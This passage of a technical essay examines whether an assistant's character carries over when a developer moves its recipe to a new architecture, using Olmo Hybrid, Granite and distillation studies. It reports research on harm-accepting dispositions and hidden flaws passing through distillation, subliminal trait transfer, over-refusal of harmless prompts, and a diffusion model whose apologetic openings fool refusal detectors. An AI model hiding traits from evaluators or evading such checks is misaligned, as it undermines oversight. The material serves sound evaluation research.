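Researchers could train a Llama and a Qwen base model with the same recipe until the two matched on a large set of behavioural tests. They would then record internal measurements, such as truth scores, and predict how each model would behave under new conditions, including long tasks with tools and conversations with reasoning turned off. Using the gain that Huang and Cai calculated for sycophancy, they could measure how much adding the internal measurements improves predictions based on behaviour alone.

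If the gain stayed near zero across many traits, behavioural tests would be enough in practice. A clearly positive gain would mean the models differed in ways those tests missed. The researchers should also compare internal measurements with additional behavioural tests that take equal effort, since more tests might reveal the same differences.

Internal measurements have a small advantage at most, on existing evidence. The persona models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained with SFT defended about 7% of claims whose truth score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, and the researchers found no such relationship within topics in the model with emergent misalignment. They also did not test whether truth scores predict more than earlier behaviour does.

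A second experiment could test causes. If two matched models behaved differently in a new situation, researchers could change the suspected internal signal in one of them and check whether its behaviour became more like the other's. If it did, the signal would be at least part of the cause. If it did not, the measured difference might be unrelated to how the models act.

The two sides could still disagree about differences that appear only after more training. Someone who equates character with behaviour can say that new training produces a new model, so the original two did have the same character. Someone who equates it with the causes of behaviour will say the original models already differed. Either way, a company that lets customers fine-tune its assistant has to deal with the difference.

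## Re-running a recipe on a new architecture

A company that adopts a new base model usually changes both the architecture and the pretraining text. Most comparisons between model families, including the cross-tuning of OLMo and T5, don't separate the two. Tice and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the text. The reverse experiment is rarer because it requires pretraining a second model on the same text.

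### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3

Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers. A transformer's attention layers store a record of each token so that they can refer back to it directly when processing later ones. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with every token, which saves memory but can lose details. A hybrid model has both kinds of layer.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, came closest to a controlled comparison. They took the design of Olmo 3 7B and replaced three of every four attention layers with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. The layer's summary is a grid of numbers, S, which it updates for each token:

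S_new = α · S_old (I − 2γ k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

Here k works like a label and v like the content stored under it. The factor α, between 0 and 1, scales down everything stored so far. Depending on γ, the bracket weakens, erases or reverses what was stored under the same label, and the last term adds the new content.

The two models differ mainly, but not only, in architecture. They are close in size (7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters), and both were trained on about 6 trillion tokens. However, Olmo Hybrid used a slightly improved data mix developed for the larger Olmo 3 32B, a smoother learning-rate schedule, larger batches in midtraining and a different method for handling long documents.

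The post-training had three stages: SFT on long reasoning traces, SFT on direct answers, and DPO. The last two stages used the same data as Olmo 3's. In the first stage, the researchers added examples of tool use, which increased training tokens by about 5%. The comparison stops before reinforcement learning.

| Score | Olmo 3, after SFT | Olmo Hybrid, after SFT | Olmo 3, after DPO | Olmo Hybrid, after DPO |
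|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 67.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 51.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| Chat answers, rated by a judge model (AlpacaEval) | 21.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

Across 15 tests, the average gap between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid was 2.5 points after the first SFT stage, 2.0 after the second and 5.1 after DPO. On competition mathematics, the two models began DPO with the same score and trained on the same pairs, but Olmo 3 gained 17 points and Olmo Hybrid only 3. On the chat test, Olmo Hybrid gained more. In *Value Drifts*, Llama and Qwen also moved apart under DPO.

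The comparison covers only one training run per model, and AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 13-point gap there amounts to about four problems. Scores also depend on the software that runs the model. Olmo Hybrid's dropped sharply unless the researchers turned off two speed optimisations. They suspect that one of these introduces tiny rounding errors, which build up as a recurrent layer repeatedly updates its summary. Storing the summary at higher precision gave similar scores to turning that optimisation off. Without such fixes, a developer could easily mistake a software problem for a change in the model.

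These tests measure capabilities. The chat test comes closest to measuring character, but a judge may prefer an answer for its content, its length or its manner. Merrill and colleagues did not test safety and list this as a limitation, so the best-controlled change of architecture provides no evidence about refusals, sycophancy or values. Both models are public, so others could run the safety benchmarks from *Olmo 3* on them without training anything.

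### Safety scores for other designs

IBM did publish safety scores for its Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025. At three sizes, the family includes both a transformer and a hybrid. About nine-tenths of the hybrid's layers are Mamba-2, another recurrent design. Soule and Bergmann report in *IBM Granite 4.0* that IBM trained all the models on samples from the same 22-trillion-token corpus, with the same post-training regimen and chat template (the markup that separates the speakers). For the two smaller sizes, IBM's *granite 4.0 h 1b base* model card lists the same token count for both designs at each stage of pretraining.

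The scores below come from two more model cards, IBM's *granite 4.0 h micro* and IBM's *granite 4.0 h 1b*. Higher is safer.

| Safety score, transformer → hybrid | 350M | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 97.1 → 96.6 | 93.4 → 96.4 | 97.1 → 96.3 |
| AttaQ | 82.5 → 81.8 | 85.3 → 82.9 | 86.1 → 84.4 |

No gap exceeds 3 points. The hybrid scored lower on AttaQ at all three sizes, but all three gaps would point the same way a quarter of the time by chance. The results suggest that a developer can replace most of a model's attention layers and keep its responses to harmful requests roughly the same.

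Both benchmarks use harmful or adversarial questions, so they don't show whether the models refuse harmless requests equally often. Some of IBM's post-training data are internal, so outsiders can't check how closely the two models' training matched. Five days after releasing the 3B hybrid, IBM added a default instruction to its chat template, telling the model to give professional, accurate and safe responses. An instruction like this can change a model's apparent character without any training, so a fair comparison needs the same one for both models.

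Evidence on other designs is more indirect. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that transformer, recurrent and hybrid models represent refusal in similar ways, although researchers have to look for it in a different place in each. The models came from different makers, so the result doesn't show what one recipe would do to all of them. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) studies safety in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA has no matched left-to-right model trained with the same recipe. There seems to be no published study that trains different designs with one recipe and compares their persona, sycophancy or value priorities.

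### What a developer can hold fixed

Even a developer who copies every file and setting will not give the new model exactly the same training.

| Component | What can stay the same | What changes with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | The prompts and answers | Which examples teach the model something new |
| Teacher | The model and its instructions | How well its answers suit the student |
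| Reward model or judge | The frozen model and its instructions | The answers it has to score |
| On-policy data | The prompts and sampling settings | Every answer the model writes |
| Learning rate | The number | How much each step changes behaviour |
| KL penalty | The coefficient | The starting model it refers to |

SFT data are the easiest component to keep, but the old dataset may not suit the new model. Developers usually adjust their data to fix the current model's mistakes, and a new base model may make different ones. Merrill and colleagues expect that adapting the data to the hybrid would improve its weak reasoning scores. Such changes may help the new model, but they make the recipe less like the original.

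The chat template should stay the same where possible. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training a student on a teacher's answers to harmless tasks can weaken the student's existing refusals, and that the choice of template can make this worse.

A developer can also reuse the same teacher, but it may work better for some students than for others. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the choice of teacher affected how safe the students became, and larger teachers were not consistently better. Training on one small teacher's reasoning traces cut the general usefulness of Qwen 2.5 14B by about half.

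Rebuilding the reward model from the new base can change which values it rewards, so reusing the old one unchanged removes one source of difference. A judge model that applies written principles is also easy to keep if the developer has its weights, but if it runs on another company's service, that company may change or retire it.

On-policy data change when a recipe is re-run on a new model, because that model generates them. Reusing the old model's answers would keep the data the same but could defeat their purpose. For example, if a developer repeated *Open Character Training* with the old model's rejected answers, training would discourage habits the new model might not share and could miss the new model's own.

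The learning rate and the KL coefficient are just numbers, but the same number can have a different effect. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid with a version of DPO that divides by the length of each answer in tokens, |y|:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) )

The effective strength for a whole answer is β/|y|. With β = 5, as they used, this is 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token one. If a new base model splits the same text into 20% fewer tokens, β/|y| rises by 25%, so training keeps the model closer to its starting point, π₀, even though β is the same. The starting point also changes with the base model.

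A developer could instead match the effect of a setting. For the learning rate, this might mean choosing the value at which the new model fits held-out SFT answers about as well as the old model did. That would rule out the possibility that one model learned less from the data, though it wouldn't guarantee the same character.

### Distilling the old assistant

A developer who already has an assistant with the right character could use it as the teacher. The simplest form of distillation is SFT on the old assistant's answers. The new model can also learn to match the old one's probabilities for each next token. In on-policy distillation, the new model writes the text, and training minimises

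KL(π_new ‖ π_old) = Σ π_new(v) · log( π_new(v) / π_old(v) )

at each position, where the sum covers every possible next token v. This has the same form as the KL penalty, but with the old assistant in place of the starting model. If the training text covered every situation and the new model could match the probabilities perfectly, none of the new base's inclinations would survive.

Distillation can transfer traits that nobody wrote down. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people for its task and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same science and technical questions. The researchers kept correct answers that contained no harmful requests or refusals, and trained smaller models on them. In the test, a model managing an operation had to choose between its goal and avoiding a stated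 risk to people.

| Share of choices that avoided harm | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 25% | 56% | 31 points |
| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 59% | 28 points |
| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 52% | 23 points |

About three-quarters of the gap between the teachers carried over to Granite, a model from a different maker, through training on answers unrelated to harm. Much of the effect came from the roughly 2% of tokens on which the two teachers would have differed. Leaving these tokens out of the training reduced the gap by 59% in Granite and 29% in Qwen2.5.

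The effect depended on the pair of models. When the teachers were versions of Mistral Small instead, the Granite students hardly differed. The students also showed no consistent pattern in refusing openly harmful requests, but the teachers barely differed on those.

Re-running a recipe would lose some of these unwritten traits, because the new base model fills in whatever the recipe leaves out. Distillation keeps more of them, which helps if the developer likes the old assistant's unplanned habits but hurts if the assistant has flaws that nobody has noticed. Later safety training may not remove those flaws. In Tang and Yen's experiment, preference optimization made the students avoid harm more often, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than the student of the unmodified teacher.

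Distillation also loses some of the teacher's behaviour. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found that training on a teacher's answers preserves its broad properties, but mostly not behaviour that appears only under a rare condition. Matching the teacher's probabilities preserved more of that behaviour. If an assistant responds in a special way to someone in danger, for instance, but none of the distillation prompts involves such a person, the new model may never learn that response.

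Some traits can also get worse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models refused 32% of harmless prompts about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned ones, but they leaked less private information. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distillation usually check whether the student has kept the teacher's abilities, not whether safety traits have carried over.

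The choice also depends on how much better the new base model is. Training on the old assistant's answers teaches the new model the old one's mistakes as well as its manner, so a developer might train on those answers only for prompts where character matters and use the ordinary recipe for mathematics and code.

### Hidden traits and shared initialization

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal, even after the researchers had filtered out any explicit reference to it. But the effect did not appear between models that started from different weights, so it does not strengthen the case for using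 distillation to carry traits to a new architecture.

A simplified calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that created the preference. Let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, and one training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

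Δ = η JᵀJ δ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, whatever the training text is about. A step on number sequences therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, and may also give the student the animal preference. If the student has different starting weights, its J is different and δ is no longer the difference between its weights and the teacher's, so the calculation doesn't guarantee this. A new architecture is an extreme case, because its weights don't correspond to the old ones.

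In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the effect survives without shared weights. They used number sequences and small base models, mostly from the Pythia family, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and how much the animal's probability typically rose in those students.

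| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without shared weights, but it is much weaker and less reliable. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student's general language ability declined.

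On-policy distillation worked better across models. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities reveal its preference more directly than numbers do. Even when the text doesn't mention animals, the teacher gives words for bears a slightly higher probability. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, the transfer fell sharply.

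Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile and depends on training only a small set of added weights, since it disappeared when they trained the whole network. However, Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model. The disagreement may be due to settings such as the learning rate.

A developer moving to a new architecture shouldn't rely on subliminal learning to preserve a character. Pythia and OLMo differ in design but are both transformers, so these results don't cover a move to a recurrent or hybrid model. Most of the tests also concerned preferences for animals, which may not transfer the way honesty does. But the old assistant's flaws may still pass to the new model, even if the developer filters out answers that visibly show them.

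### Checks before accepting the new model

The new model will differ from the old one on any test, if only by chance, so the developer needs to know how large a difference to tolerate. A natural standard is how much two runs of the old recipe on the old base differ when they use different random seeds. If those two runs differ by nine points on some test, a nine-point gap between the old and new models is no evidence that the character changed.

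A small test that finds no difference is also weak evidence that the models match. Suppose both models refuse 10% of harmless requests, and the developer wants to show that their rates are within 3 points of each other. With the usual 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success, each model must answer about

n = 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 · (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.03² ≈ 1,700

separate prompts. With a few hundred, the developer would probably be unable to rule out a 3-point gap. The calculation covers only the choice of prompts, so variation between training runs comes on top of it.

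Before comparing scores, the developer should check that its measuring tools work on the new architecture. Olmo Hybrid shows why the same weights should be run under more than one software setting. Refusal detectors can also fail. In *Beyond Token Positions*, after researchers inserted the opening of a compliant answer, the diffusion model sometimes began with an apology and then gave the harmful instructions. A detector that looks for "I can't help" near the start would count this as a refusal.

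The tests should include harmful and harmless requests, several kinds of pressure to agree, and dilemmas in which values conflict. They should also go beyond the situations in the training data, because models often behave alike in those situations but differently in others. Averages can hide differences, as they did for sycophancy, so the developer should compare the models prompt by prompt.

If the new model is a hybrid, the developer should also repeat the persona and refusal tests late in long conversations, which matters less when one transformer replaces another. A hybrid's recurrent layers compress earlier text, so an instruction at the start of a long conversation may lose its influence at a different rate than in a transformer. The influence could last longer in a hybrid. When the same method was used to extend both models' context windows, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored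 70.9 on finding and using information in texts of about 64,000 tokens. But a model may be able to find an instruction and still stop following it.

Testing after every training stage makes it easier to find the cause of a mismatch. The largest gaps between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid appeared during DPO, so changing the SFT data first would probably have been the wrong fix. If customers can fine-tune the new assistant, the developer should also train both models briefly on something harmless, such as school mathematics, and test their refusals again.

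If the new model fails on one trait, the developer can add examples of the wanted behaviour. For the Gemini traits that came from the teacher's answers, adding such examples worked better than deleting examples of the unwanted behaviour. The developer then has to repeat the other tests, because training one trait can change the rest.
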